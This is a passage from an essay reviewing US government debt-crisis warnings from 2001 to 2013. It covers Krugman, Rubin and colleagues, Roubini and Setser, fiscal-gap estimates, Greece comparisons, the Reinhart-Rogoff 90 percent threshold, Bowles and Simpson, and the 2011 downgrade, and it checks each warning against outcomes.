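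Auerbach and Yagan's finding weakens the most reassuring explanation for the fall in debt in the 1990s, which is that Congress reacts when debt gets high. If that explanation is right, the episode is evidence against later warnings only as long as Congress still reacts. The economic boom doesn't offer the same reassurance, because nobody in 1992 had planned on it.

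## Warnings of a dollar crash and an entitlement crisis: 2001 to 2008

The warnings resumed once the surpluses had turned back into deficits. Some forecasters warned that lenders would lose confidence, push up interest rates and abandon the dollar. Others warned that the government had promised retirees more than it could plausibly raise in revenue. Forecasters often used one warning to support the other, but the two need different evidence. Lenders can change their minds in a week, so a forecast that they will soon do so can be proved wrong within a few years. Most of the promised benefits were decades away, and Congress could cut them without harming bondholders.

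### Krugman's mortgage

*A Fiscal Train Wreck* (Krugman 2003), a New York Times column, combined the two warnings. The economist Paul Krugman had just switched to a fixed-rate mortgage because he was "terrified" of what would happen to interest rates once investors understood the deficits. By then, CBO had changed its ten-year projection from a surplus to a deficit of $1.8 trillion, and Krugman thought at least $3 trillion was realistic.

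Krugman expected interest rates to rise partly because the government was saving less, an argument he took from a textbook by Gregory Mankiw, President Bush's chief economist. But the cost of Social Security and Medicare scared him more. He quoted Peter Fisher, a Treasury official who had compared the government to an insurance company that ignores future claims. Krugman predicted that politicians would eventually print money to pay the bills, and that interest rates would soar as investors saw this coming. He set no date, said it would not happen right away, and made an exception for "Japanese-style deflation".

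The 10-year Treasury yield was about 3.6 percent when the column appeared, and it never rose much above 5 percent before the financial crisis. The average 30-year mortgage rate rose from about 5.6 percent to a peak of 6.8 percent in 2006, so locking in a rate was reasonable. But the Federal Reserve had raised its short-term rate from 1 to 5.25 percent as the economy recovered, and long-term rates rose much less. If investors had been worried about inflation or insolvency, long-term rates should have risen the most.

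In *Mistakes?* (2010), Krugman counted this forecast as one of his two big professional errors. He had expected bond investors to lose faith in American governance, and they did not. By then he supported large deficits, and Mankiw, quoted by PBS, asked why Krugman's 2003 reasoning did not apply even more strongly now that the budget was worse. Krugman distinguished temporary borrowing in a depressed economy from permanent tax cuts in wartime. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't explain his error, because the deficits of 2003 were the kind he considered dangerous and investors still bought the bonds. His other lesson, that markets "give certain countries a lot of leeway", explains more.

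### How confidence might collapse

Rubin, Orszag and Sinai (2004), in *Sustained Budget Deficits*, gave a fuller account of the danger. Robert Rubin had been Clinton's Treasury secretary, and Peter Orszag later ran the White House budget office. CBO's baseline at the time showed deficits totaling $1.4 trillion over ten years. Rubin, Orszag and Sinai assumed that Congress would extend the tax cuts, keep other taxes from rising automatically, let spending grow with population and prices, and pay for Medicare's new drug benefit. These assumptions raised the total to about $5 trillion, or 3.5 percent of GDP a year.

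Such deficits ordinarily harm the economy gradually. Rubin and colleagues estimated that each extra $100 of deficit raises private saving by $25, raises borrowing from abroad by $25 and reduces domestic investment by $50. They also estimated that the projected deficits would raise long-term interest rates by 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with a balanced budget.

Rubin and colleagues thought the larger danger was a sudden, self-reinforcing loss of confidence, much like the one Dynan and Elmendorf later described. It might start if investors feared that the government would resort to inflation or that Congress would deadlock. Rubin and colleagues put more weight than Dynan and Elmendorf on the dollar, which would fall as investors moved their money into other currencies. Foreigners, who owned more than a third of the debt, might be especially nervous because the whole country, not only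 its government, was borrowing heavily abroad.

Rubin and colleagues said repeatedly that nobody could know when such a crisis might start. They also called the risk perhaps the strongest reason to avoid large deficits, though it was the hardest part of their argument to test. A Cato Institute paper compared their claims with US and international data and found no support for them.

They answered the objection that interest rates were low by arguing that the Federal Reserve was holding down short-term rates. The gap between long-term and short-term rates was unusually wide, which they said might reflect future deficits, though they admitted that a weak economy could also explain the wide gap. By late 2006 the gap had disappeared, although Congress had done nothing about the long-term budget.

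The deficits were worse than Rubin and his coauthors had feared. From 2004 to 2013 they totaled about $7.4 trillion, largely because of the recession. One forecast in the paper had debt rising to about 50 percent of GDP by 2013, but debt passed 70 percent. The 10-year Treasury yield nevertheless fell, from above 4 percent when Rubin presented the paper to an average of about 2.4 percent in 2013.

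### The hard landing of 2005 or 2006

In an interview excerpted in *Calpundit Interviews Paul Krugman* (2003), Krugman had suggested that China's central bank might trigger a crisis if it stopped buying Treasury securities. *Will the Bretton Woods 2 Regime Unravel Soon?* (Roubini and Setser 2005) turned this idea into a forecast with a deadline.

The United States had a current account deficit of about $660 billion in 2004, meaning roughly that it spent that much more abroad than it earned there and had to borrow the difference. Foreign central banks supplied most of the money. Asian central banks in particular bought dollars to keep their currencies cheap and their exports competitive, then put many of those dollars into Treasury securities. Economists called the arrangement Bretton Woods 2, after the postwar system of fixed exchange rates. According to published estimates, it lowered long-term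 Treasury yields by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, though Nouriel Roubini and Brad Setser guessed closer to 2.

Roubini and Setser argued that the United States couldn't keep borrowing so much from abroad, and they applied the arithmetic of the government's debt ratio to the country's foreign debt. If the interest rate on that debt equals the growth rate, the debt stops rising relative to GDP only when the country's external deficit before interest is zero. In 2004 that deficit was 5.8 percent of GDP. Closing it would require a much weaker dollar, and anyone holding dollars would lose money. Roubini and Setser calculated that a 33 percent rise in China's currency would cost China 10 percent of its GDP, and that the loss would grow the longer China kept lending.

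They saw a "meaningful risk" that the system would unravel before the end of 2006. That would cause a hard landing, with a sharp fall in the dollar, a rapid rise in long-term interest rates, falling stock and house prices, and a severe slowdown. Other economists disagreed mostly about timing. Peter Garber, who had helped develop the idea of Bretton Woods 2, expected the system to last another eight years because China needed export jobs for millions of farm workers.

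In a 2006 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Good thing Michael Mandel read my 2004 paper, not my 2005 paper*, Setser specified what would prove the forecast wrong. He wrote that he and Roubini would be partly wrong if the system lasted through 2006, and wrong "period" if it lasted in its current form through 2008. They would also be wrong if the United States cut its foreign borrowing while interest rates stayed low.

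The current account deficit kept growing at first, reaching 7 percent of GDP in late 2005, according to Setser's testimony to Congress, *Ongoing risks from the large US current account deficit* (2006). Oil exporters kept more of their savings in dollars than he had expected, and China bought some $250 billion of reserves in a year without the inflation he had predicted. By the end of 2006, in *Wrong about 2006. Right about 2007?*, he called the warning "at best premature". China's potential losses probably also made a crash less likely, because although they gave China a reason to stop buying dollars eventually, they discouraged it from starting the fall.

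### Adding up promises to retirees

While working at the Treasury in 2002, the economists Jagadeesh Gokhale and Kent Smetters began estimating the government's long-term shortfall. They published their estimate of $44 trillion in 2003. Knowledge at Wharton noted that the official debt was then $3.8 trillion.

They wanted a single number for the difference between everything the government was due to pay and everything it would collect:

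**fiscal gap = debt held by the public + present value of future non-interest spending − present value of future revenue**

The present value of a future payment is the amount that would grow into it if invested today. They used a discount rate of 3.65 percent, excluding inflation, which makes a dollar due in 2080 worth about 7 cents. To find the gap, they projected spending and revenue for every future year as if policy never changed, converted each year's shortfall to present value, and added the results to the existing debt.

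Gokhale and Smetters (2006), in *Fiscal and Generational Imbalances*, raised the total to $63 trillion. The Medicare drug benefit that Congress passed in 2003 accounted for $24 trillion of this. The gap was $4.1 trillion over the first ten years, slightly less than the existing debt. Over 75 years it was $23.6 trillion, so 63 percent of the total came from shortfalls after about 2079.

A small example shows why such totals move so much. Suppose a health program will cost $100 billion more than its revenue next year, and the shortfall then grows at a constant rate forever. The present value of all the shortfalls is $100 billion divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Suppose next year's GDP is $10 trillion and the economy grows by 2 percent a year after inflation.

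| Discount rate | Growth of the shortfall | Present value | Share of all future GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2% | $5 trillion | 1% |
| 3% | 2% | $10 trillion | 1% |
| 4% | 3% | $10 trillion | 2% |
| 3% | 3% | no limit | no limit |

Lowering the discount rate from 4 to 3 percent doubles the gap in dollars, but a tax of 1 percent of GDP would close it in either case. Faster growth in health costs also doubles the gap, and the tax has to double with it. (In reality costs cannot outgrow the economy forever, since they would eventually exceed it.)

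The actual estimates show a similar pattern. When Gokhale and Smetters changed the discount rate by a quarter of a percentage point either way, the gap ranged from $49 trillion to $84 trillion, but only from 7.4 to 9.2 percent of future GDP. Changing the growth of health costs by half a point gave a range of $52 trillion to $76 trillion, or 6.8 to 9.8 percent of future GDP. The percentages are much more informative than the dollar figures that made the headlines.

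In *The Forty-Four Trillion Dollar Deficit Scare*, Baker and Rosnick (2003) calculated that the original estimate of a $44 trillion gap equaled 6.5 percent of future GDP. That is a lot, but federal taxes had risen by 4.6 percent of GDP in two years during the Korean War. The estimate also assumed that health costs, even apart from aging, would grow about 1 percentage point a year faster than the economy for most of the century. Without this extra growth the gap fell to $10 trillion, so by their figures more than three-quarters of the "entitlement crisis" came from a forecast of medical costs.

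Gokhale and Smetters considered the assumption conservative because health costs had grown faster in the past. But in the 2010s, Medicare spending per enrollee grew more slowly than GDP per person, and the drug benefit cost far less in its first decade than officially estimated.

### Whether a promised benefit is a debt

Laurence Kotlikoff, an economist at Boston University, took the argument furthest in *Is the U.S. Bankrupt?* (Kotlikoff 2005), which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published in 2006. He used a later estimate by Gokhale and Smetters that put the gap at $65.9 trillion. He wrote that closing it would require an immediate and permanent doubling of income taxes, or a two-thirds cut in Social Security and Medicare. He added that abolishing everything Congress funds by annual appropriation, including the military, would not be enough.

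Kotlikoff thought official debt was a useless measure because it depends on what the government calls its transactions. A government that takes $1,000 from each young worker and pays the same worker $1,000 in old age has no debt if it calls the payments a tax and a benefit. If it instead says that it borrows the $1,000, repays $1,500 with interest, and charges the retiree a $500 tax, it owes $1,000 per worker, although everyone pays and receives the same amounts. On this view, a government that cannot keep its promises to retirees is as bankrupt as one that cannot repay its bonds.

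The main objection is that Congress can change promised benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no contractual right to Social Security, and in 1983 Congress raised the retirement age and began taxing some benefits. Gokhale and Smetters themselves wrote that changing policy changes the implicit debt. Congress could have voted to remove the $24 trillion that a single earlier vote had added to it.

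Kotlikoff's argument is strong as an account of how much future generations will have to pay, but much weaker as a prediction of a debt crisis. When a bond matures, the government has to borrow again to repay it, and lenders can refuse. Future retirees have no loans to renew, and cutting their benefits would make bondholders safer. The fiscal gap very likely means that some people will pay higher taxes or receive less than promised under current law, but that can happen through ordinary legislation.

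The gap also can't be used to predict when a crisis will come. *Who do you trust, Kotlikoff or the market?* quotes Kotlikoff telling senators, a decade after the paper, that the country was "broke today", with a gap of $210 trillion. Kotlikoff put a slightly smaller estimate, $205 trillion, at 10.3 percent of future GDP. Gokhale and Smetters had put the gap at 8.2 percent in their update, so most of its apparent tripling in dollars came from a larger present value of future GDP.

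### Walker's tour and the simulated credit rating

In 2005 David Walker, the head of GAO, began the Fiscal Wake-Up Tour to warn the public about entitlement spending, joined by the Concord Coalition and budget experts from Brookings and the conservative Heritage Foundation. The speakers disagreed about taxes and benefits, but told audiences in dozens of cities that current policy could not continue. Walker often cited a GAO simulation in which balancing the budget in 2040 would require cutting federal spending by 60 percent or doubling taxes. He left GAO in 2008 to run a foundation that Peter Peterson had set up to campaign on the debt. That summer the documentary *I.O.U.S.A.* brought the tour to cinemas.

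The 2040 date came from a simulation that assumed unchanged policy, like the ones GAO had published in the 1990s. Walker was warning about what would happen decades later if nobody acted, so the absence of a crisis by 2008 did not show whether he was right.

In March 2005 the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's published a simulation with earlier dates. The agency projected deficits and debt with no change in policy, then estimated the rating a country with such finances would normally get. Under the simulation, US government debt would pass 200 percent of GDP by mid-century, IPE reported. Allentuck (2005), in *Aging population a threat to bond market investors*, reported that the US rating would fall to junk, meaning too risky for cautious investors, around 2029. France's rating would fall that far between 2020 and 2025, Germany's between 2025 and 2030, and Britain's by 2035. In a year-by-year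 version that circulated that June, the United States would lose its top AAA rating in 2017 and fall to junk sooner, in 2026.

The agency repeated the exercise in 2006 for 32 advanced economies. According to Investment Executive, the agency projected that ratings would start to slip early in the 2010s and fall much faster in the 2020s. By the 2040s, every country but Canada, Austria and Denmark would have deficits typical of junk-rated governments. A test that almost every rich country fails is of little use for predicting which of them lenders will abandon first.

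Standard & Poor's was not offering its simulation as a prediction. Early in 2005 it had no near-term plans even to review the US rating, the NZ Herald reported. Its 2011 update showed the rating falling to junk status by 2030, but it said explicitly that it did not expect this to happen, because policymakers would sooner or later act, according to RYT9's *Updated Aging Report On The U.S. Incorporates The Government's 2010 Tax Agreement*.

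The first downgrade came in 2011, six years before the 2017 date, but the rating then stopped falling. The year-by-year version put the United States at BBB+ in 2025, three steps above junk, while the actual rating that year was still AA+, one step below the top. The other two large agencies also removed their top ratings, in 2023 and 2025, but cut no further.

### The rush into Treasury bonds

The financial crisis that did come began with mortgages. House prices had been falling since 2006, and banks in the United States and Europe had invested heavily in securities backed by home loans. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders could not tell which other institutions were insolvent. They sold stocks, corporate bonds and mortgage securities, and bought Treasury securities.

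The 10-year yield fell from about 4 percent in the summer of 2008 to just above 2 percent by the end of December. On December 9 the Treasury sold four-week bills at zero interest. The dollar rose against most currencies, and China became the largest foreign owner of Treasury securities. Although the government was heading for a deficit of nearly 10 percent of GDP, the largest since the Second World War, it could borrow at lower rates than before.

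In *The end of Bretton Woods 2?*, written that autumn, Setser conceded that the crisis had not happened the way he and Roubini had described, but he still saw it as a crisis of the same system. Foreign central banks had taken the risk that the dollar would fall, but they did not lend directly to American households. Private investors sold Treasury securities to the central banks and put the proceeds into riskier mortgage securities, and this private lending collapsed. The mortgages behind privately issued securities had grown from about $1 trillion to $3 trillion between the end of 2003 and mid-2007.

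This is a reasonable account of how foreign money fed the housing boom, and Setser was right that the country's foreign borrowing would shrink abruptly. The current account deficit fell from about 6 percent of GDP in 2006 to under 3 percent in 2009, during a severe recession. But interest rates were very low as it fell, an outcome he had said would prove the forecast wrong. A bond investor who acted on the forecast would have sold Treasury securities shortly before they became especially valuable to own.

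The events of 2008 are therefore strong evidence against the claim that foreign lenders would abandon the Treasury at the first serious shock. They are weaker evidence against the mechanism that Rubin and colleagues described, because investors were fleeing private borrowers and the government was the safest alternative. If investors had doubted the government's willingness to repay them in sound money, it is unclear where they would have gone or whether yields would have fallen. Krugman's exception for deflation became relevant when consumer prices fell slightly in 2009, but it does not explain why the forecast failed in the five years before the crisis.

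The 2008 crisis barely weakened the entitlement argument, because it had never depended on what investors would do that year. But the crisis showed that the argument was a poor guide to the source of the next increase in debt. The oldest baby boomers turned 62 in 2008, and few boomers had retired when the debt ratio jumped from 35 percent in 2007 to more than 50 percent in 2009. Even the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget supported a large temporary increase in the deficit to fight the recession, while warning that large permanent deficits would be dangerous once the economy recovered.

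## Comparisons with Greece and the two-year deadline: 2009 to 2013

The US government borrowed $1.4 trillion in fiscal 2009 and more than $1 trillion in each of the next three years. Over the same period, Greece lost access to private lenders. A new Greek government disclosed in October 2009 that the deficit was about twice what its predecessor had reported, and by May 2010 Greece needed a rescue loan from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In November 2010 Republicans won control of the US House of Representatives, and many of the new members had campaigned against the debt.

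Forecasters became much more willing to name dates once Greece gave them a current example of a debt crisis in a rich country and Congress wanted to hear about it. At a January 2011 hearing, printed in the Senate Budget Committee's *Concurrent Resolution on the Budget Fiscal Year 2012* (2011), the chairman, Kent Conrad, said the government was borrowing about 40 cents of every dollar it spent. Jeff Sessions, the committee's senior Republican, said the only real question was how much time was left before a crisis. In February, in *e21's David Malpass Testifies before the Senate Budget Committee* (2011), the economist David Malpass described "a full-blown fiscal crisis underway", although the Treasury could borrow for ten years at about 3.5 percent that day.

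### Ferguson and Greenspan

The historian Niall Ferguson wrote in *A Greek Crisis is Coming to America* (Financial Times, February 11, 2010) that US government debt was "a safe haven the way Pearl Harbor was a safe haven in 1941". He expected the crisis to reach Britain soon but gave no date for the United States.

Ferguson argued that a debt explosion makes investors fear default or a falling currency, so they demand higher real interest rates, which slow the economy. He thought only the Federal Reserve and China had kept American yields down. The Federal Reserve was about to stop buying, and China's share of new Treasury securities had fallen from about 47 percent in 2006 to an estimated 5 percent in 2009. He cited Morgan Stanley's assumption that the 10-year yield would rise from about 3.5 to 5.5 percent during 2010, and put the extra interest at up to $300 billion a year. A rise of 2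 percentage points would cost that much only on $15 trillion of debt, which was more than even the gross debt at the time, and the government would have paid the higher rate only as it refinanced old bonds.

The 10-year yield peaked at about 4 percent in April 2010 and ended the year at 3.3 percent. Ferguson had also warned that interest could rise from a tenth of federal revenue to a fifth and then a quarter. Interest was about 8 percent of revenue in 2013 and did not approach a fifth until the mid-2020s. He also wrote that "gross federal debt in public hands", a phrase that mixes up two measures, would pass 100 percent of GDP within two years. In 2012 gross debt was about 100 percent of GDP and debt held by the public was 70 percent.

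Alan Greenspan, who had retired from the Federal Reserve, was more careful. In *U.S. Debt and the Greece Analogy*, a Wall Street Journal article of June 18, Greenspan (2010) accepted that the government can always create the dollars it owes, but warned that the Treasury might have to pay much higher interest to find buyers for its debt. He found it "regrettable" that inflation and long-term rates had stayed low, because this made politicians complacent.

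Greenspan's main evidence was the 10-year swap spread. In an interest-rate swap, one party pays a fixed rate and receives a rate that varies with the market. The spread is the fixed rate minus the Treasury yield, and it is normally positive because the government is a safer borrower than a bank. It had fallen from 0.77 percentage points in September 2008 to −0.13 in March 2010, so the Treasury was paying more than the private rate. Greenspan called the spread a "canary in the coal mine", but it recovered within weeks as the Greek crisis drove investors into Treasury securities. It turned negative again in 2015 and has been negative most of the time since, without any debt crisis. Economists mostly attribute these later negative spreads to rules that make it expensive for banks to hold Treasury securities.

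He acknowledged that low rates might last "for months, or even well into next year", but warned that they could jump without notice. They had done so between October 1979 and February 1980, when the 10-year yield rose by almost 4 points. But inflation was above 10 percent then, compared with about 1 percent when he wrote.

That November Greenspan predicted that Congress would pass something like the deficit plan then under discussion, and that "the only question" was whether it would do so before or after a bond market crisis, according to Global Macro Monitor's *Greenspan* (2010). Congress passed no such plan, and there was no bond market crisis. Early in 2011 he said that the chance of avoiding bond-market or inflation trouble over the next two or three years was "probably better than 50-50". He was one of the few forecasters of the period to give a probability, and the following years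 were quiet, as he had thought slightly more likely.

### Where the Greek comparison failed

Ferguson knew that Greece could not devalue its currency or easily leave the euro, but he thought these "idiosyncrasies" distracted from a fiscal problem that all Western countries shared. His critics thought these constraints were the main cause of the crisis. Mitchell (2010), in *Person the lifeboats!*, accused him of confusing one monetary system with another. *Alan Greenspan Again*, on Pragmatic Capitalism, criticized Greenspan on the same grounds, arguing that Greece in effect uses a foreign currency while the United States issues its own. Paul Krugman insisted that "America isn't Greece", as Zelinsky recounts in a blog post on the dispute.

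The Federal Reserve can create dollars to buy unwanted Treasury securities, while Greece could not create euros. Investors who sold Greek bonds could buy German ones without leaving the euro, so money left Greece. Investors who sell Treasury securities get dollars, and if they exchange them for other currencies, the dollar falls, which helps American exporters. Greece had no currency of its own that could fall, so its whole adjustment had to come through spending cuts, tax increases and falling wages.

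Ownership of the debt was a weaker argument. Foreigners owned roughly three-quarters of Greek government debt and about half of US debt. Many of America's foreign lenders were central banks that held dollars as reserves, which made them less likely to pull out suddenly than the commercial banks that had lent to Greece. But Japan would have been a better example than the US of a government borrowing mainly from its own citizens.

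Ferguson's own figures are a good way to test the currency argument. He cited IMF estimates of how much each country had to cut its deficit over the decade to restore stable finances. The US figure, 8.8 percent of GDP, was almost the same as Greece's. The table adds approximate 10-year yields for July 2012, near the worst of the euro crisis.

| Country | Tightening needed, share of GDP | Currency | 10-year yield, July 2012 |
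| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 13% | own | 0.8% |
| Britain | 13% | own | 1.5% |
| Ireland | 9% | euro | 6% |
| Spain | 9% | euro | 7% |
| Greece | 9% | euro | 26% |
| United States | 8.8% | own | 1.5% |

The two countries in the worst fiscal position by this measure were borrowing very cheaply, while every country in the group that used the euro was in trouble. In 2011 the economist Paul De Grauwe pointed out the contrast between Britain and Spain. Six countries are too few to prove much, and the euro countries also had weaker banks and deeper recessions. But Spain's later experience supports the critics. On July 26, 2012, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's 10-year yield fell from above 7 percent to about 4 percent by the end of 2013, even though its debt ratio kept rising.

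Wolf (2010), in *Niall Ferguson Is Wrong On U.S. & Greece*, rejected the comparison and dismissed Ferguson's claim as "hysteria", but agreed that American policy was too loose for the long run. He thought tightening too soon was the more immediate danger. James Galbraith went further in 2011, arguing that even the long-run projections were alarming only because they assumed high interest rates.

### The 90 percent threshold

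The number that politicians cited most came from *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by gross government debt. They averaged each country's growth within each group, then averaged across countries. Average growth was 4.1 percent a year with debt below 30 percent of GDP, 2.8 percent in both middle groups, and −0.1 percent with debt above 90 percent. Median growth in the top group was higher, at 1.6 percent.

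Conrad told his committee in January 2011 that gross federal debt would soon equal GDP, and that many economists considered anything above 90 percent a "danger zone". He accurately described the 2010 finding as a loss of about one percentage point of growth. In *Fiscal Crisis*, a Senate speech that March, Sessions (2011) said that at 90 percent a country also risks "a catastrophic adjustment, some sort of crisis". The 2010 finding was about growth and included no test of when crises start.

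Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce the result for a class and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their spreadsheet, and in April 2013 Herndon published the errors with two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. The table shows the countries whose debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP at some point.

| Country | Years above 90% | Average growth in those years | Figure used in 2010 |
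| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | left out |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | left out |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | left out |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| Britain | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Average, each country counted equally | | 1.9% | −0.1% |
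| Average, each year counted equally | 110 | 2.2% | |

The famous spreadsheet error skipped five countries, including Belgium, but lowered average growth by only about 0.3 percentage points. The treatment of New Zealand mattered much more. The 2010 calculation omitted four of its high-debt years in the late 1940s, three of which had very fast growth. That left only 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6 percent (mistyped as 7.9). Because every country counted equally, this one year had as much weight as 19 years of British data. The other six countries in the 2010 calculation averaged 1.2 percent growth.

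With the corrections, and with every year counted equally, average growth in the four groups is 4.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 2.2 percent. Growth is still slower at high debt, but it no longer stops when debt reaches 90 percent of GDP.

Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but denied choosing data to suit their conclusion. They said they had not yet checked the early postwar figures for some countries when they wrote the paper. They defended counting countries equally because otherwise a few countries with long spells of high debt would dominate the results. They also pointed out that, even after the correction, growth in the highest-debt group was only a little more than half that in the lowest-debt group. They added that in a longer study published in 2012, they and Vincent Reinhart had found growth 1.2 percentage points lower during long periods of high debt.

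Equal weighting is generally reasonable, but not when one of the seven entries is a single terrible year. The larger problem is that slow growth can cause high debt. A recession raises the debt ratio by shrinking GDP and tax revenue, so the two would go together even if debt did no harm. The economist Arindrajit Dube found in the corrected data that high debt was linked more closely to slow growth in the preceding years than in the following ones. The American figure of −2.0 percent is also misleading, because it covers the years after the Second World War, when the government stopped buying weapons for the war.

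### Two years, or less

On March 8, 2011, Erskine Bowles, a former chief of staff to President Clinton, and Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, appeared before the Senate Budget Committee. They had just led President Obama's commission on the debt. Their plan would have cut deficits by about $4 trillion. Eleven of the 18 members supported it, three fewer than it needed to go to Congress.

Bowles called the coming trouble "the most predictable economic crisis in history". Conrad asked what would happen if Congress failed to agree on something roughly as large as the commission's proposal. Bowles answered that the crisis might come in two years, or a little sooner or later. He imagined that "our bankers over there in Asia" would begin to doubt American promises and stop buying US debt. Simpson first said he thought the crisis would come before two years, then said "to me it will not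 be a year."

Neither Bowles nor Simpson explained how he had arrived at the date. Bowles referred to "the former Chairman of the Fed" and to the rating agency Moody's, so he probably got the two years from Greenspan, who had thought trouble in that time slightly less likely than not. Senator John Thune told the same hearing that Greenspan had put the chance of a bond market crisis at 50 percent. Two days later Sessions quoted Bowles and Simpson on the Senate floor and cited the 90 percent threshold and the news that the world's largest bond fund had sold its Treasury securities. Some of the forecasters were repeating each other, so these signs of danger were less independent than they sounded.

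Some of Bowles's other claims are easier to check. He said that interest would cost $1 trillion a year by 2020 if Congress did nothing, and it cost about $345 billion. He also said that two decades of double-digit growth would not solve the problem. The debt equation gives a different answer. With growth at 10 percent and interest at 5 percent, the government could run a primary deficit of 3 percent of GDP forever and the debt ratio would settle at 66 percent, almost exactly where it was in 2011. (Nobody expected such growth, of course.)

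On March 8, 2013, the 10-year yield was 2.1 percent, down from 3.6 percent on the day Bowles testified. China owned more Treasury securities than it had two years before.

Bowles's forecast applied only if Congress did nothing, and Congress did act. It capped annual appropriations in August 2011 and raised taxes on high incomes in January 2013. Automatic spending cuts began on March 1, a week before the deadline. The White House estimated the ten-year savings at about $2.5 trillion, not counting the automatic cuts. That was a good part of what the commission wanted, although Congress left Social Security and most of Medicare unchanged.

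The timing makes it hard to credit these laws with averting a crisis. If lenders had been close to panic in March 2011, yields should have risen that spring and summer, while Congress was deadlocked. They fell instead, and the 10-year yield was only about 2 percent in November, when a special committee failed to agree on further savings.

### Gross bets against the Treasury

Bill Gross, who ran the $236 billion Total Return fund at the investment company PIMCO, invested his clients' money according to a similar view. He sold the fund's last Treasury securities in February 2011. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pimco's Gross boosts bet that Treasury bond yields will surge* (2011), the fund's position in government bonds was minus 3 percent by the end of March. A negative position usually means that a fund has borrowed bonds and sold them, which makes money if their price falls.

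In PIMCO's March letter to investors, *Two-Bits, Four-Bits, Six-Bits, a Dollar*, Gross calculated that the Federal Reserve had bought nearly 70 percent of new Treasury debt since its latest purchase program began. He asked who would buy the debt after June 30, when the program was due to end. He thought yields were about 1.5 percentage points too low, because the 10-year yield usually follows nominal GDP growth, which he expected to be 5 percent. In April he wrote that the government was "out-Greeking the Greeks", as quoted in Fox Business' *PIMCO Now Betting Against U.S. Government Debt*.

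As scheduled, the Federal Reserve stopped adding to its holdings, and other buyers replaced it at lower yields. The 10-year yield fell from about 3.2 percent on June 30, 2011, to 1.9 percent at the end of the year. Treasury securities returned 9.6 percent in 2011 up to December 20, while Gross's fund returned 3.6 percent, according to Goff (2011) in *'Stinker of a year' triggers exodus from Gross' Total Return Fund*.

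Gross's loss is weaker evidence about debt crises than it looks, because his error was mostly about the recovery. He said in a May letter for PIMCO, *The Caine Mutiny Part 2*, that he had sold mainly because yields were lower than inflation, and less because of the government's finances. *PIMCO says betting against debt was a mistake* (Brandimarte, 2011) reports that he admitted in August that his mistake had been to expect the economy to keep growing at 2 percent.

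He had also predicted that the government would default by stealth, through inflation, a weaker dollar and interest too low to compensate savers. The prediction about interest held from late 2011 to mid-2013, when people who bought 10-year Treasury securities could expect to earn less than inflation. But the fall in yields that hurt new buyers also made existing bonds more valuable, so investors who had ignored his advice to sell gained the most.

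### The downgrade of August 2011

In the summer of 2011, House Republicans refused to raise the debt ceiling without spending cuts. Congress and Obama reached a deal on August 2, about when the Treasury expected to run out of room to borrow. On August 5, Standard & Poor's lowered the US rating from AAA to AA+, the first time the country had lost the agency's top rating. The agency objected to the brinkmanship and to the size of the deal's savings, which were about $2.1 trillion when it had been looking for $4 trillion. Before the downgrade, Treasury officials found that the agency's analysts had overstated the next decade's debt by $2 trillion. Standard & Poor's corrected the figure but went ahead with the downgrade.

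When markets opened on Monday, investors sold stocks and bought the bonds that Standard & Poor's had just downgraded. Stock prices fell almost 7 percent, and the 10-year yield fell from 2.6 to 2.4 percent. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep its short-term rate near zero for at least two more years, which pushed yields down further. By late September the 10-year yield was about 1.7 percent.

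Yields fell after the downgrade because investors who were worried about a new recession and about Italy and Spain still bought Treasury securities for safety. The fall does not mean that they approved of American budget policy. In Greece, however, almost any bad news raised the government's borrowing costs. A debt spiral starts with that kind of increase, which is missing in the United States as long as bad news lowers borrowing costs there.

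### How a crisis was supposed to start

Burman (2010), in the Milken Institute Review, described how the crisis itself might unfold by comparing the Treasury market to the market for mortgage securities before 2008. In this account, while interest rates are low, the government can easily afford its debt, so its bonds seem safe, which keeps rates low. Even investors who suspect a bubble may stay in because they expect to get out in time. Then something makes a few investors worry about default, and a debt spiral begins.

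Burman thought the most likely trigger was a sale by China, which owned about $800 billion of Treasury securities. China might sell because it feared losses, because it no longer needed American customers, or to gain a strategic advantage. If private buyers disappeared, the Treasury would have to either sell its bonds to the Federal Reserve, which would cause high inflation, or default, which would ruin the banks that owned them. Foreign governments might offer a rescue loan in return for harsh budget cuts, but Americans might decide that default was less painful.

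He thought there was "no magic threshold", but suggested 60 percent as a rough guide, since more than half of countries with debt crises had owed less than that. Those figures were for countries' debts to foreigners, so they are a poor guide to US government debt, which passed 60 percent of GDP that same year. His debt forecast was much better. He expected debt to reach 100 percent of GDP by 2023 if politics continued as usual, and it reached about 97 percent, partly because of the pandemic. He also called CBO's assumption of a 3 percent real interest rate wildly optimistic, but real rates in the following decade were mostly far below that.

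*This Way Down to a Debt Crisis*, published around the end of 2010 by the Committee for Economic Development, a business-led policy group, presents its scenarios as newspaper articles from the future. The first is dated July 29, 2012. In it, Congress is divided and deadlocked after the 2010 election and ignores the debt commission. Debt approaches 70 percent of GDP. Both presidential candidates rule out painful measures, so investors conclude that nobody will fix the budget for another four years. Meanwhile, Europe recovers and China lets its currency rise, which gives investors somewhere else to put their money. Central banks raise interest rates, rating agencies downgrade the United States, and a debt spiral begins.

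The political part of this story was nearly right, but the financial part was almost the reverse of what happened. Three days before the date on the imagined article, Draghi promised to save the euro. That same week, the 10-year Treasury yield fell to about 1.4 percent, then a record low.

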